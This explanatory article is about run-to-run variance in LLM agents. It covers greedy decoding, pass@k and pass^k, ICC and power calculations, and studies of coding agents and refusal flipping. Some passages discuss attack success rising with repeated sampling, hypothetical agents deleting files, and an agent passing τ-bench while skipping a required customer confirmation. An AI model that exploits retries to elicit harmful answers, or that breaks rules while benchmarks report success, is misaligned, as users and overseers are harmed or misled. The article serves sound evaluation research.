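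For a user, the more useful property would be what *Stochastic CHAOS* calls semantic stability, where the meaning or outcome stays the same under small changes. A model could have this property without being deterministic, if its wording varied from run to run but it always asked before deleting. How much real models vary when people reword a request has to be measured, since it can't be inferred from bitwise determinism.

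### An agent rarely gets the same input twice

A chatbot might receive the same question many times, but an agent's input also includes tool outputs, which vary from run to run. Some scaffolds also put the current date in the instructions, so the inputs of two runs on different days differ before the agent acts.

In an invented example, an agent runs on a perfectly deterministic server with greedy decoding. It receives the same task on Monday and Tuesday, to free up space in a project folder, and its instructions contain no date.

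| Step | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Model's input | The task | The same task |
| Model's output | List the folder | List the folder |
| Tool's reply | build_4f2a, notes.txt; disk 91% full | build_9c07, notes.txt; disk 91% full |
| Model's next input | Task, command and Monday's reply | Task, command and Tuesday's reply |
| Logits for "ask" and "delete" | 5.02 and 5.00 | 5.00 and 5.01 |
| Model's output | Ask the user | Delete the build folder |

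Deterministic decoding guarantees that the first commands match, because their inputs are identical. The program that created the build folder named it randomly, so the inputs for the second commands differ by four characters and the guarantee no longer applies. In this example, that difference is enough to reverse a close decision. If the developer replayed Monday's run with the same inputs, the agent would ask the user every time.

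Most differences in file names won't have such an effect. But the chance that the inputs stay identical falls quickly as a run gets longer. Suppose each tool reply has a 95 percent chance of being the same, character for character, in two runs. After twenty replies, the two histories would match only about 36 percent of the time.

Agents also change their environment. After an agent tidies a folder, a second run starts from the tidy folder. Anyone who wants to repeat the first run has to restore the files, which is harder if the agent deleted some that had no copy.

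Khatchadourian distinguishes two ways to repeat an agent's run. In a live rerun, the agent calls its tools again and gets whatever they now return, so the developer can see how it behaves in a changing world. In a controlled replay, the developer supplies frozen tool replies or a frozen copy of the environment to see how the agent behaves when the world stays the same.

A recording of the old replies is the easiest kind of frozen environment to make, but Khatchadourian warns that it fails if the agent makes a request that isn't in it. With perfectly deterministic decoding and an unchanged agent, this can't happen, because the agent will repeat its old requests exactly. But if the developer changes the prompt to see whether that fixes the problem, the agent may run a new search for which the recording has no result. Simulated tools avoid this because they can compute a reply to a new request.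 *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) used ten simulated tools, including a calendar, an email service and a calculator, which always returned the same output for the same input. This removes the tools as a source of variation in the experiment, but agents in real use usually don't have such tools.

### What one greedy answer leaves out

A greedy test doesn't show how probable the alternatives were. In the opening example, greedy decoding writes "list" whether "delete" has a probability of 9 percent or one in a billion.

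Greedy decoding can even miss the model's most probable action. Suppose an agent starts its reply with "First" 60 percent of the time and "Now" 40 percent of the time. After "First" it lists, moves or asks with equal probability, so each of those actions has a 20 percent chance overall. After "Now" it always deletes. Deleting is the most probable action, at 40 percent, but greedy decoding always begins with "First" and so never deletes. *Stochastic CHAOS* defines the greedy answer as the most probable complete answer, but the two can differ.

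The paper's main safety argument doesn't depend on that detail. It says that greedy tests create an illusion of robustness. Suppose that a prompt has a probability $\varepsilon$ of producing a harmful answer when the model samples, and that the greedy answer is safe. A greedy test will report no risk for this prompt. If someone draws $k$ independent samples, the chance that none is harmful is $(1-\varepsilon)^k$, so the chance of at least one harmful answer is

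$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^k$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $k = 16$, a batch of 16 samples has about a 15 percent chance of containing a harmful answer, or about one in seven. *Stochastic CHAOS* describes this as a harmful output in roughly one out of six stochastic runs, which is easy to misread because each single run still has a 1 percent risk.

The paper also gives figures for seven models, but their caption refers to "our simulations", so they are better read as an illustration of the argument than as measurements of those models. For Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate of attacks rises from 6 percent with greedy decoding to 32 percent when the attacker gets eight samples. For a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, it rises from 3 to 28 percent. The paper concludes that stronger models hide more of their risk.

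The formula is sound and applies directly to any system that samples, including the many current models whose temperature developers can't set to zero. Even where a developer can test such a system with greedy decoding, the test would measure a different system from the one users get. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) calls greedy decoding the dominant setup in research on attacks against language models, and warns that models that look robust under it may still produce harmful content a significant fraction of the time in realistic use. Sampling once per prompt only partly solves this problem. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) argues that even the hundreds of samples per prompt used in some safety evaluations are probably not enough to show how prone a model is to misbehave.

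The argument is much weaker for an agent that decodes greedily in use. On a deterministic server, the probability of a harmful output for any given input is either 0 or 1. If the greedy answer is safe, every repetition of that input will also be safe, because the 1 percent alternative never appears.

Even with deterministic decoding, the risk of harm grows as the agent handles more different inputs. Let $\varepsilon$ now be the share of inputs on which the agent's greedy action is harmful, and let $k$ be the number of different inputs it handles, drawn independently from the same mix. The same formula then gives the chance of at least one harmful action. If one folder in a thousand would lead the agent to delete something, then an agent that tidies a thousand folders has a 63 percent chance of encountering at least one. Testers have to try many different folders to find this problem, because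 repeating the same fifty adds no evidence.

The probabilities of lower-ranked tokens may still help predict how a greedy agent will behave on similar inputs. If "delete" has a probability of 40 percent on one input, a slightly different file name could plausibly make it the top token, but this seems very unlikely if its probability is one in a billion. So a developer might sample at temperature 1 during testing to find close decisions, even if the finished agent will never sample. These samples could reveal warning signs, but they wouldn't measure the agent's failure rate.

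### Refusals at different temperatures

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often models switch between refusing and complying when given the same harmful request. The study gave 876 prompts from two standard collections to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 answers. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labeled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. A prompt counted as flipping if its answers didn't all get the same label.

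Across all 20 settings, 18 to 28 percent of prompts flipped, depending on the model. The table shows how many flipped among the five seeds at a single temperature.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

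The flips at temperature zero have two causes. Larsen ran the models on vLLM without deterministic settings, so their answers could differ for numerical reasons. Llama gave identical text for all five seeds on 73 percent of prompts, but Qwen 2.5 did so on only 18 percent. The judge was also inconsistent, probably in part because it ran at its default temperature of 1. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers on 154 prompts, and the judge still gave mixed labels on nine of them, so at least nine of that model's 81 flips at temperature zero came from the judge alone. For Llama, the judge gave mixed labels to identical answers on only one of 643 prompts.

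Many flips were also smaller than a switch from refusing to complying. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the average flip rate across all settings fell from 24.9 to 11.4 percent. In a separate analysis of Llama, requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable category. Inconsistency about quoting song lyrics is weak evidence of whether an agent will delete a database. The study tested single answers from small chat models, with no tools.

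With perfectly deterministic greedy decoding, the five answers at temperature zero would be identical, and any flip would come from the judge. The results would look much better, but a prompt that had flipped between refusal and compliance would now always get the same response, which could be compliance.

Larsen also found that a single greedy answer from Llama agreed with the majority of five greedy answers 98.7 percent of the time, compared with 90.3 percent at temperature 1. So one greedy answer is a good guide to the model's other greedy answers. But agreement among greedy answers doesn't show how the model would answer at temperature 1, so this result doesn't conflict with the warning in *Stochastic CHAOS*.

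### The case for a low temperature

Lower temperatures still made the models more consistent in Larsen's study, where the average flip rate was 7.8 percent at temperature zero and 19.4 percent at temperature 1. Larsen recommends lower temperatures where safety is critical. The higher temperature didn't make the models more harmful on average, since full compliance was rarest at temperature 1, at 3 percent of answers. Larsen suspects that some of the high-temperature answers were too incoherent to help anyone.

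For an agent, the benefit can be larger, because a single unlucky draw may be enough to lose data. If an agent faced the earlier choice between "list", "move" and "delete" twenty times in one run, it would write "delete" at least once in 85 percent of runs at temperature 1 and in 27 percent at temperature 0.5. Under greedy decoding it would never write "delete", because "list" has the highest logit.

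A low temperature also makes it harder to get a harmful answer by trying again. Larsen looked at the 454 combinations of prompt and model that had produced full compliance at least once across the 20 settings. For the median combination, an attacker would expect to need only two attempts. On a deterministic greedy server, sending the same prompt again would return the same answer, so the attacker would have to change the wording. But *Stochastic CHAOS* points out that an attack that works once will then work every time. That also helps the defender, since a reliable failure is easier to reproduce and fix.

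The developer still has to test the agent at the temperature it will use in deployment. When testing and deployment both use greedy decoding, the developer's one problem is finding the inputs that matter. If the developer tests with greedy decoding but deploys at temperature 1, the agent may also fail on inputs it passed in testing.

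## How is variance across runs measured?

Researchers measure run-to-run variance by having an agent attempt the same tasks several times. An average success rate hides most of this variance. Suppose that two new agents, A and B, each try four tasks ten times, with these numbers of successes:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
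| Agent B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 50% |

Both agents succeed in half of their runs. But agent A's developer can choose to give it only tasks 1 and 2, while agent B has a 50% chance of success on every task.

### One success or all of them

The most common measure, pass@1, is the chance that a single run succeeds, averaged over the tasks. It is 0.5 for both agents. Researchers tell them apart with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds, and pass^k ("pass hat k"), the chance that all $k$ succeed.

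If an agent has tried each of $N$ tasks $m$ times and succeeded $c_t$ times on task $t$, the standard estimates are

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\left[1-\frac{\binom{m-c_t}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}\right] \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\frac{\binom{c_t}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}$$

Here $\binom{m}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ runs out of $m$. There are 120 ways to choose three of agent B's ten runs on a task. Ten of these sets of three contain only successes, so pass^3 is 10/120. Another ten contain only failures, so pass@3 is 110/120.

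| $k$ | Agent A, pass@k | Agent A, pass^k | Agent B, pass@k | Agent B, pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.778 | 0.222 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.917 | 0.083 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.996 | 0.004 |

Using the observed success rate $\hat p$ to calculate pass@k as $1-(1-\hat p)^k$ or pass^k as $\hat p^k$ is simpler but gives biased estimates. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) show this for pass@k in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, and the same is true of pass^k. If the true success rate is 0.5 and the agent makes ten runs, the estimate of pass@3 is 0.84 on average instead of 0.875. The estimate of pass^3 is 0.16 on average instead of 0.125, which makes an erratic agent look more reliable than it is.

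Pass@k comes from code generation. Chen and colleagues took it from work by Kulal and others on turning pseudocode into programs, and added an unbiased estimate. Their model Codex solved 28.8 percent of a set of programming problems with one sample each. With 100 samples per problem, at least one was correct for 70.2 percent. Pass@k is a sensible way to score a code generator because unit tests can pick out a working program and the rest can be discarded. It also favors more random sampling. For one of their smaller models, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100.

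*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for agents that have to get the same kind of request right every time. The benchmark simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, with a language model playing the customer. GPT-4o succeeded on about 61 percent of the shop's tasks in a single run, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight runs of a task, was only about 25 percent.

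That drop is smaller than it would be for an agent like B. If GPT-4o had a 61 percent chance on every task, its pass^8 would be $0.61^8$, or about 2 percent. So it must have solved some tasks nearly every time and others rarely. The gap between the two measures is still wide for newer models. On *E-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-step tool use, Kimi-K3 had a pass@3 of 88 percent and a pass^3 of 59 percent.

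Pass^k depends on both skill and consistency, since an agent can raise it by getting better at everything. *SEATauBench* (2026), a version of the customer-service tests in Southeast Asian languages, therefore divides pass^3 by pass@1 to measure robustness. The ratio is 1 for agent A and 0.17 for agent B. But the ratio still depends partly on skill. An agent with a true success rate of 90 percent on every task would have a ratio of 0.81, and one with 50 percent would have 0.25.

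### Consistency of outcomes and actions

Rabanser and colleagues measure outcome consistency without counting success as better than failure. With $\hat p_t$ for the observed success rate on task $t$, the formula is

$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}(2\hat p_t-1)^2$$

A task contributes 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Agent A scores 1 and agent B scores 0. The formula is easier to interpret as agreement between runs. Two independent runs with success rate $p$ have the same outcome with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, which lies between 0.5 and 1. Doubling that probability and subtracting 1 gives $(2p-1)^2$.

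An agent that fails every task also gets a consistency score of 1, so the score means little without a success rate. The score also tends to be too high when there are few runs. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times. With that many runs, an agent that succeeds half the time on each task would average 0.2, although its true consistency is 0. They note in the published paper that an earlier preprint misstated the calculation, so anyone who quotes the scores should check which version they come from.

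Two runs can also succeed in very different ways, which matters to someone who has to audit or undo the agent's work. For this, Rabanser and colleagues compare trajectories. One measure looks only at which types of action the agent took. It turns each run into a list of proportions, such as one third "list" and two thirds "read", and compares two such lists $P$ and $Q$ with the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

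$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = H\!\left(\frac{P+Q}{2}\right)-\frac{H(P)+H(Q)}{2}$$

$H$ is entropy in bits, as before. The divergence is 0 for identical proportions and 1 for runs that share no type of action. The other measure also accounts for the order of actions. It is the Levenshtein distance between two sequences divided by the length of the longer one. The Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. For both measures, the consistency score is 1 minus the measure's average over all pairs of runs.

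Take three runs of an agent that tidies a folder:

| Run | Actions | Which actions, compared with run 1 | Order, compared with run 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | list, read, move | – | – |
| 2 | read, list, move | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 3 | list, read, delete | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Run 2 takes the same actions as run 1 in a slightly different order, while run 3 replaces one action with a file deletion. By the order measure, run 3 is closer to run 1 than run 2 is, because a substitution counts as one difference and a swap counts as two. Neither measure gives a deletion more weight than any other action. They help show whether an agent follows a stable procedure, but a developer who worries about deletions should count them.

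Varied trajectories aren't always a fault. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent exploring several routes may cope better with obstacles, and they let users leave trajectory consistency out of the overall score.

### Differences between tasks and differences between runs

A benchmark score is an average, and it would come out differently with other runs or with other tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two effects by treating the tasks as a random sample from a much larger population of possible tasks. Let $V_{\text{tasks}}$ be the variance of the true success rates from task to task, and let $V_{\text{runs}}$ be the variance of a single run's outcome on a given task, averaged over tasks. For pass-or-fail outcomes, the variance on one task is $p(1-p)$. With $N$ tasks and $m$ runs of each,

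$$\text{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{1}{N}\left(V_{\text{tasks}}+\frac{V_{\text{runs}}}{m}\right)$$

The square root of this is the standard error, a typical distance between the measured score and the true average over the whole population of tasks.

Suppose that the observed success rates are the true ones and that the population has the same mix of tasks as the sample. Then agent A has a $V_{\text{tasks}}$ of 0.25 and a $V_{\text{runs}}$ of 0, while agent B has a $V_{\text{tasks}}$ of 0 and a $V_{\text{runs}}$ of 0.25.

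| Runs per task | Standard error, agent A | Standard error, agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Unlimited | 0.25 | 0 |

Running the same tasks more times reduces only the part of the variance that comes from differences between runs. Agent A's score could have been anything from 0 to 1, depending on which four tasks were in the test, and the developer learns nothing about other tasks by repeating those four.

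Most agents are somewhere in between. Miller works through a case where the true success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so that $V_{\text{tasks}}$ is 1/12 and $V_{\text{runs}}$ is 1/6. Running each task twice cuts the variance of the score by a third, running it four times cuts it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. Doubling the number of tasks would cut it by half with the same total number of runs as running each task twice. So someone who has a fixed number of runs and only wants an accurate average should use as many different tasks as possible, and repeat tasks only when there are no more to add. But with a single run per task, they couldn't tell agent A from agent B.

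A common mistake is to count every run as independent evidence. For Agent A's 40 runs, the usual formula for independent results gives a standard error of 0.08, about a third of the correct value. Miller warns against this kind of pooling because runs of the same task tend to have similar results. The same problem arises when tasks are related, such as one math question in ten languages. For a benchmark of that kind, Miller found that correcting for the groups of related tasks raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 percentage points.

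Even the right formula can mislead on a small benchmark, because the usual error bars assume that the average follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that these error bars usually understate the uncertainty when there are fewer than a few hundred data points. In an extreme case, if an agent passes all four of its tasks every time, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though the agent might fail other tasks.

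### Lowering the temperature to reduce variance

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero for the test just so that each task needs only one run, unless the purpose is to study the model at that temperature.

In the earlier example, success rates at temperature 1 are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If each task is a true-or-false question that the model answers with one token, perfect greedy decoding turns a 60 percent success rate into 100 percent and a 40 percent rate into 0. $V_{\text{runs}}$ falls from 1/6 to 0, but $V_{\text{tasks}}$ rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for a single run is 1/4 per task either way, so greedy decoding doesn't make the score more precise. It also makes repeated runs useless, whereas at temperature 1 they could reduce the variance toward 1/12 per task.

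Greedy decoding can also shift the average. If success rates are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, the true average at temperature 1 is 67 percent, but greedy decoding scores 75 percent.

An agent's run contains many choices, so its success rate won't round up or down this neatly, but the average can shift much more. On one scaffold, Bjarnason and colleagues saw a coding agent's score fall from 31 to 20 percent when they lowered the temperature from 1 to 0. The spread between runs was no smaller at temperature 0 in any of their six comparisons.

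### Intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC, turns the same split into a single number between 0 and 1:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{V_{\text{tasks}}}{V_{\text{tasks}}+V_{\text{runs}}}$$

Psychologists and medical researchers use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) to check whether repeated measurements of the same patient agree. Here, tasks take the place of patients. Agent A has an ICC of 1, and agent B has an ICC of 0.

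Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, propose that researchers report the ICC alongside accuracy. They tested agents on 165 GAIA questions, which require reasoning and tools and have three levels of difficulty, and on 50 FRAMES questions, which require combining facts from several documents. Each agent answered each question 64 times. The table shows the results for GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search. The last column is calculated from the reported ICC and variance between tasks.

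| Questions | Model | Accuracy | ICC | $V_{\text{tasks}}$ | $V_{\text{runs}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA Level 1 | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.56 | 0.100 | 0.078 |
| | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.77 | 0.185 | 0.054 |
| GAIA Level 2 | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.66 | 0.119 | 0.061 |
| | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.75 | 0.187 | 0.064 |
| GAIA Level 3 | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.30 | 0.019 | 0.044 |
| | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.63 | 0.160 | 0.094 |
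| FRAMES | GPT-4o | 63.5% | 0.74 | 0.174 | 0.063 |
| | GPT-5 | 77.3% | 0.50 | 0.088 | 0.089 |

On Level 3, the hardest, GPT-5's results on the same question varied about twice as much from run to run as GPT-4o's, as the last column shows. Mustahsan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that GPT-5 was more consistent as well as more accurate, because its ICC was twice as high. Its ICC was higher because it could solve some of the questions and not others, which made $V_{\text{tasks}}$ eight times larger. GPT-4o failed almost every time on almost every question, which is consistent behavior, but its results differed so little between questions that even a small amount of luck kept its ICC low. Outcome consistency is roughly $1-4V_{\text{runs}}$, so GPT-4o would score about 0.83 on Level 3 and GPT-5 about 0.62.

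They also advise trusting an improvement in accuracy only if the ICC improves too. FRAMES is a counterexample in their own data. GPT-5 had a much lower ICC than GPT-4o and was in fact less consistent, but its 14-point lead in accuracy was too large to be explained by chance variation between runs, which contributes a standard error of about 0.7 points to the difference with 64 runs of 50 questions. The lead is less certain to hold on the other 774 FRAMES questions, but that depends on the choice of questions, and a higher ICC would not settle it.

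The ICC works better for another use that Mustahsan and colleagues suggest, which is breaking ties between agents with about the same accuracy on the same tasks. For pass-or-fail outcomes, the variance between tasks and the variance between runs add up to the average success rate times the average failure rate. If two agents both score 73 percent, the sum is about 0.2 for each, so the one with the higher ICC must vary less between runs.

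Estimates of the ICC also depend on the number of runs. For GPT-4o on Level 3, the estimate fell from 0.43 with two runs per question to 0.34 with eight and 0.30 with 64. Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that 8 to 16 runs are enough for the easier questions but that complex reasoning needs at least 32. Much of the decline probably comes from their formula, which estimates $V_{\text{tasks}}$ from the spread of the observed averages. Those averages vary partly by chance, so the formula overestimates $V_{\text{tasks}}$ by about $V_{\text{runs}}/m$. Subtracting that amount would make small experiments more useful.

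*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses a corrected estimate, but its ICC has a different meaning because it groups the runs by agent configuration within each task. A high ICC here means that the score separates the configurations well from the noise. Pooling raw scores from several tasks would inflate the ICC, because differences between tasks would count as differences between configurations.

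Mustahsan and colleagues counted any run longer than 120 seconds as a failure and graded with another language model, so their $V_{\text{runs}}$ also includes variation from timeouts and inconsistent grading.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Statistical power is the probability that an experiment will detect a real improvement of a given size, such as a gain of two percentage points from changing an agent's scaffold. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent power and accept a 5 percent chance of reporting a difference when there is none.

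Bjarnason and colleagues calculated the number of runs this takes on SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark with 500 tasks. In their experiments, the score of a complete run through the benchmark typically had a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 1.5 points. If each version of the agent goes through the benchmark $m$ times, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2/m}$. It has to exceed 1.96 of these standard deviations to count as significant at the 5 percent level. For that to happen 80 percent of the time, the true gain $\Delta$ has to be another 0.84 standard deviations larger, or 2.8 in total. Solving for $m$ gives

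$$m = 2\left(\frac{2.8\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2 = 2\left(\frac{2.8\times 1.5}{2}\right)^2 \approx 8.8$$

So each version needs nine complete runs, for 9,000 task attempts in total. Halving the gain to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed, so detecting a one-point gain takes 36 runs of each version.

With one run of each version, the experiment would detect a two-point gain about 16 percent of the time. The worse version would score higher about one time in six.

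This calculation includes only the variation between runs, so it shows how to find out which version is better on these 500 tasks. A claim about software tasks in general also has to allow for the choice of tasks. Miller's formula for the number of tasks does this:

$$N = \frac{2.8^2}{\Delta^2}\left(\omega^2+\frac{V_A+V_B}{m}\right)$$

$V_A$ and $V_B$ are the two agents' values of $V_{\text{runs}}$, and $\omega^2$ is the variance across tasks of the difference between their true success rates. For example, $\omega^2$ is zero if one agent is 2 points better on every task, and large if each agent is much better than the other on some tasks.

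In one of Miller's examples, both agents' per-task success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1 with a correlation of 0.5, which makes $\omega^2$ equal to 1/12. (Miller gives 1/9, apparently an arithmetic slip.) Even with unlimited runs per task, detecting a two-point gain would then take about 1,600 tasks, and a 500-task benchmark could reliably detect only gains of 3.6 points or more. Two versions of the same agent probably agree much more closely, so comparing them would take fewer tasks.

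The formula assumes a paired comparison, where the tester subtracts one agent's result from the other's on each task and then averages the differences. This removes the effect of task difficulty that both agents share, without requiring extra runs. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), pairing can let testers detect differences several times smaller, especially when results vary more between runs than between questions.

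Repeating runs can't make up for having too few tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a comparison with five tasks and three runs of each. Averaging the repeats left five paired differences to analyze, and there would still have been five with a hundred runs of each task. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) studies a single task in depth, with 52 runs of each pairing of agent and model. It scores the finished work on a continuous scale instead of as pass or fail, which can reveal differences between runs that would all count as passes. This shows in detail how much an agent varies on that task, but not whether it varies as much on others.

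### Comparing agents and trusting one

Pass@1 is usually the best measure for deciding which of two agents is more capable, provided that both attempt the same tasks, preferably several times, and the tester reports a paired standard error. It uses the data efficiently and doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of $k$. Yao and colleagues kept pass@1 as their main measure for comparing agents even though they had just introduced pass^k.

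The right measure for deciding how to use an agent depends on what happens after a failure. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) links pass@k to whether retries can rescue a task. They can if something checks each result and a failed attempt does no damage. A programmer with good unit tests might therefore prefer agent B, which has about a 92 percent chance of solving each of the four tasks within three tries. But pass@k is the wrong measure for an agent that has permission to take destructive actions. If the first run deletes the database and the second would have done the job properly, pass@2 still counts a success.

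Someone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised should look at pass^k, with $k$ set to the number of times in a row the agent has to get the task right. The success rate on each task is even more useful, because an average over tasks would not show that agent A is perfectly dependable on two of them.

The definition of success matters at least as much as the formula. *τ-bench* checks the final state of the database and whether the agent gave the customer the necessary information. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could break the shop's rules by processing a return without asking the customer to confirm it, and still pass. Such an agent could skip the confirmation every time and have a pass^8 of 1.

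A developer who cares about deletions can instead count a run as a success if the agent deletes nothing it shouldn't, and calculate pass^k from that. But ten runs would most likely miss a failure as rare as the one-in-500 deletion on the nearly full disk, and the estimate of pass^k would then be 1 for every $k$ up to 10.

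## How much do agents vary in practice?

When researchers run the same agent through a benchmark several times, its total score usually changes by only a few points, but many individual tasks switch between success and failure. These switches mostly cancel out in the total.

### Sixty thousand runs on coding tasks

In a February 2026 study, Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 trajectories from agents working on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. In each task, an agent must fix a reported problem in a real software project, and automated tests check the result. The researchers paired each of three open-weight models with each of two scaffolds and tested every pair at temperature zero and at the temperature the model's developers recommend. They ran each of the twelve resulting setups through the whole benchmark ten times.

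Qwen3-32B is a general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters, and DeepSWE-preview is a version of it with extra training for use in coding agents. Devstral-2 is a coding model with 123 billion parameters. The researchers wrote the simpler scaffold, nano-agent. The other scaffold, R2E-Gym, has more features, and DeepSWE-preview's developers used it to train their model. The table shows the average percentage of tasks solved and the standard deviation between runs.

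| Model and scaffold | Recommended temperature | Score at that temperature | Score at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 0.6 | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 1.0 | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
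| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 0.2 | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

The best and worst scores across ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the setup. Someone who ran the benchmark only once could have reported any score between the best and the worst. The choice of scaffold changed Devstral-2's score by much more than this. It solved 64 percent of the tasks with one scaffold and 35 percent with the other.

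The spread at temperature zero was larger in four of the six rows and the same in the other two. A standard deviation from ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter, so the increases may be due to chance. But there is no sign of the large drop many developers would expect.

Results on individual tasks varied much more than total scores. DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym had a pass@1 of 34.4 percent, a pass@5 of 52.9 percent and a pass^5 of 15.5 percent. The difference between pass@5 and pass^5 is the share of tasks with mixed results, meaning at least one success and one failure in five runs. That share was 37 percent, even though the agent's total score had a standard deviation of only 1.5 points. Devstral-2 on nano-agent was more consistent, with a pass@5 of 76.2 percent and a pass^5 of 49.1 percent, but it still had mixed results on 27 percent of the tasks.

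Later studies at temperature zero found similar switching. *WatchPoint* (2026) compares two setups for web development that differ only in what happens after a failed first attempt, so their first attempts should have matched. With one model, 11.5 percent of 980 tasks passed in one setup and failed in the other, and with another model 12.7 percent of 820 tasks did. *ReFold* (2026) reports two runs of each of seven versions of an agent on the same 50 tasks. In six of the seven pairs, the number of tasks passed changed by no more than three, although between two and seven tasks switched from pass to fail and between two and seven from fail to pass.

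### How one word changes a run

Django, a toolkit for building websites, has a component called Paginator that divides a long list into pages. In one SWE-bench task, the agent has to change Paginator so that programmers can loop over the pages directly. Bjarnason and colleagues compared two runs of Qwen3-32B on this task, both using nano-agent at temperature zero.

In both runs, the agent began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning and concluded that it should find where Paginator is defined. In one run, it then wrote "Let me search for the Paginator class", guessed which file contained the class, and looked only there. In the other, it wrote "Let me check the Django source code" and searched the whole directory.

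The guess about the file was correct, but the agent inserted the new code in the wrong place. This broke the file's syntax, and the run failed. In the run with the wider search, the agent examined more of the surrounding code, found the right place and passed. Bjarnason and colleagues attribute the difference in outcome to the searches. That is plausible, but the two texts continued to differ after the first command, so a later difference may have mattered more.

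Runs usually diverge even earlier than this. For DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent, the median first difference between two runs came at token 5 at temperature 1 and at token 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B on the same scaffold, it came at token 9 at temperature 0.6 and at token 32 at temperature 0.

Two runs at temperature zero can split only where tokens are nearly tied or a tool returns something different. These points are rarer than the places where sampling can pick a different token, but a trajectory contains thousands of tokens. If the chance of splitting were the same at every token, a median of 56 tokens before the split would mean a chance of about 1.2 percent per token, and two runs would have about a four in a million chance of staying identical for 1,000 tokens.

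Setting the temperature to 0 also doesn't make runs converge again after they diverge, which is probably why scores vary as much as they do at temperature 1. By the time an agent edits its first file, two runs at temperature 0 have been diverging for almost as long as two runs at temperature 1.

### How temperature affects success

Lowering the temperature to zero reduced DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points on one scaffold and 15 on the other, more than a third of the tasks it had been solving. The scores of Qwen3-32B and Devstral-2 hardly changed. This is unsurprising for Devstral-2, because its recommended temperature of 0.2 is already close to greedy decoding. At 0.2, a token that is twice as likely as another at temperature 1 becomes 32 times as likely.

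Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that random exploration helps DeepSWE-preview solve problems. Experiments with other agents suggest, more specifically, that randomness helps because greedy decoding can leave an agent stuck. *GPTNT* (2026) had pairs of agents play a cooperative bomb-defusal game. At temperatures of 0.3 and below, models got caught in loops of the same useless thoughts and actions, so the experiments used 0.6. Such a loop can sustain itself because a history full of one action makes that action the most probable next step, which greedy decoding always chooses.

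An agent can also fail to finish. *Scrouting* (2026) describes a small agent that searches a codebase for the files relevant to a task. On 450 tasks, it found the right files at a rate of 0.11 with greedy decoding and 0.31 with a single run at temperature 0.9. It gave an answer only 21 percent of the time with greedy decoding, compared with 72 percent at the higher temperature. Its answers were somewhat better with greedy decoding, but too few to make up the difference.

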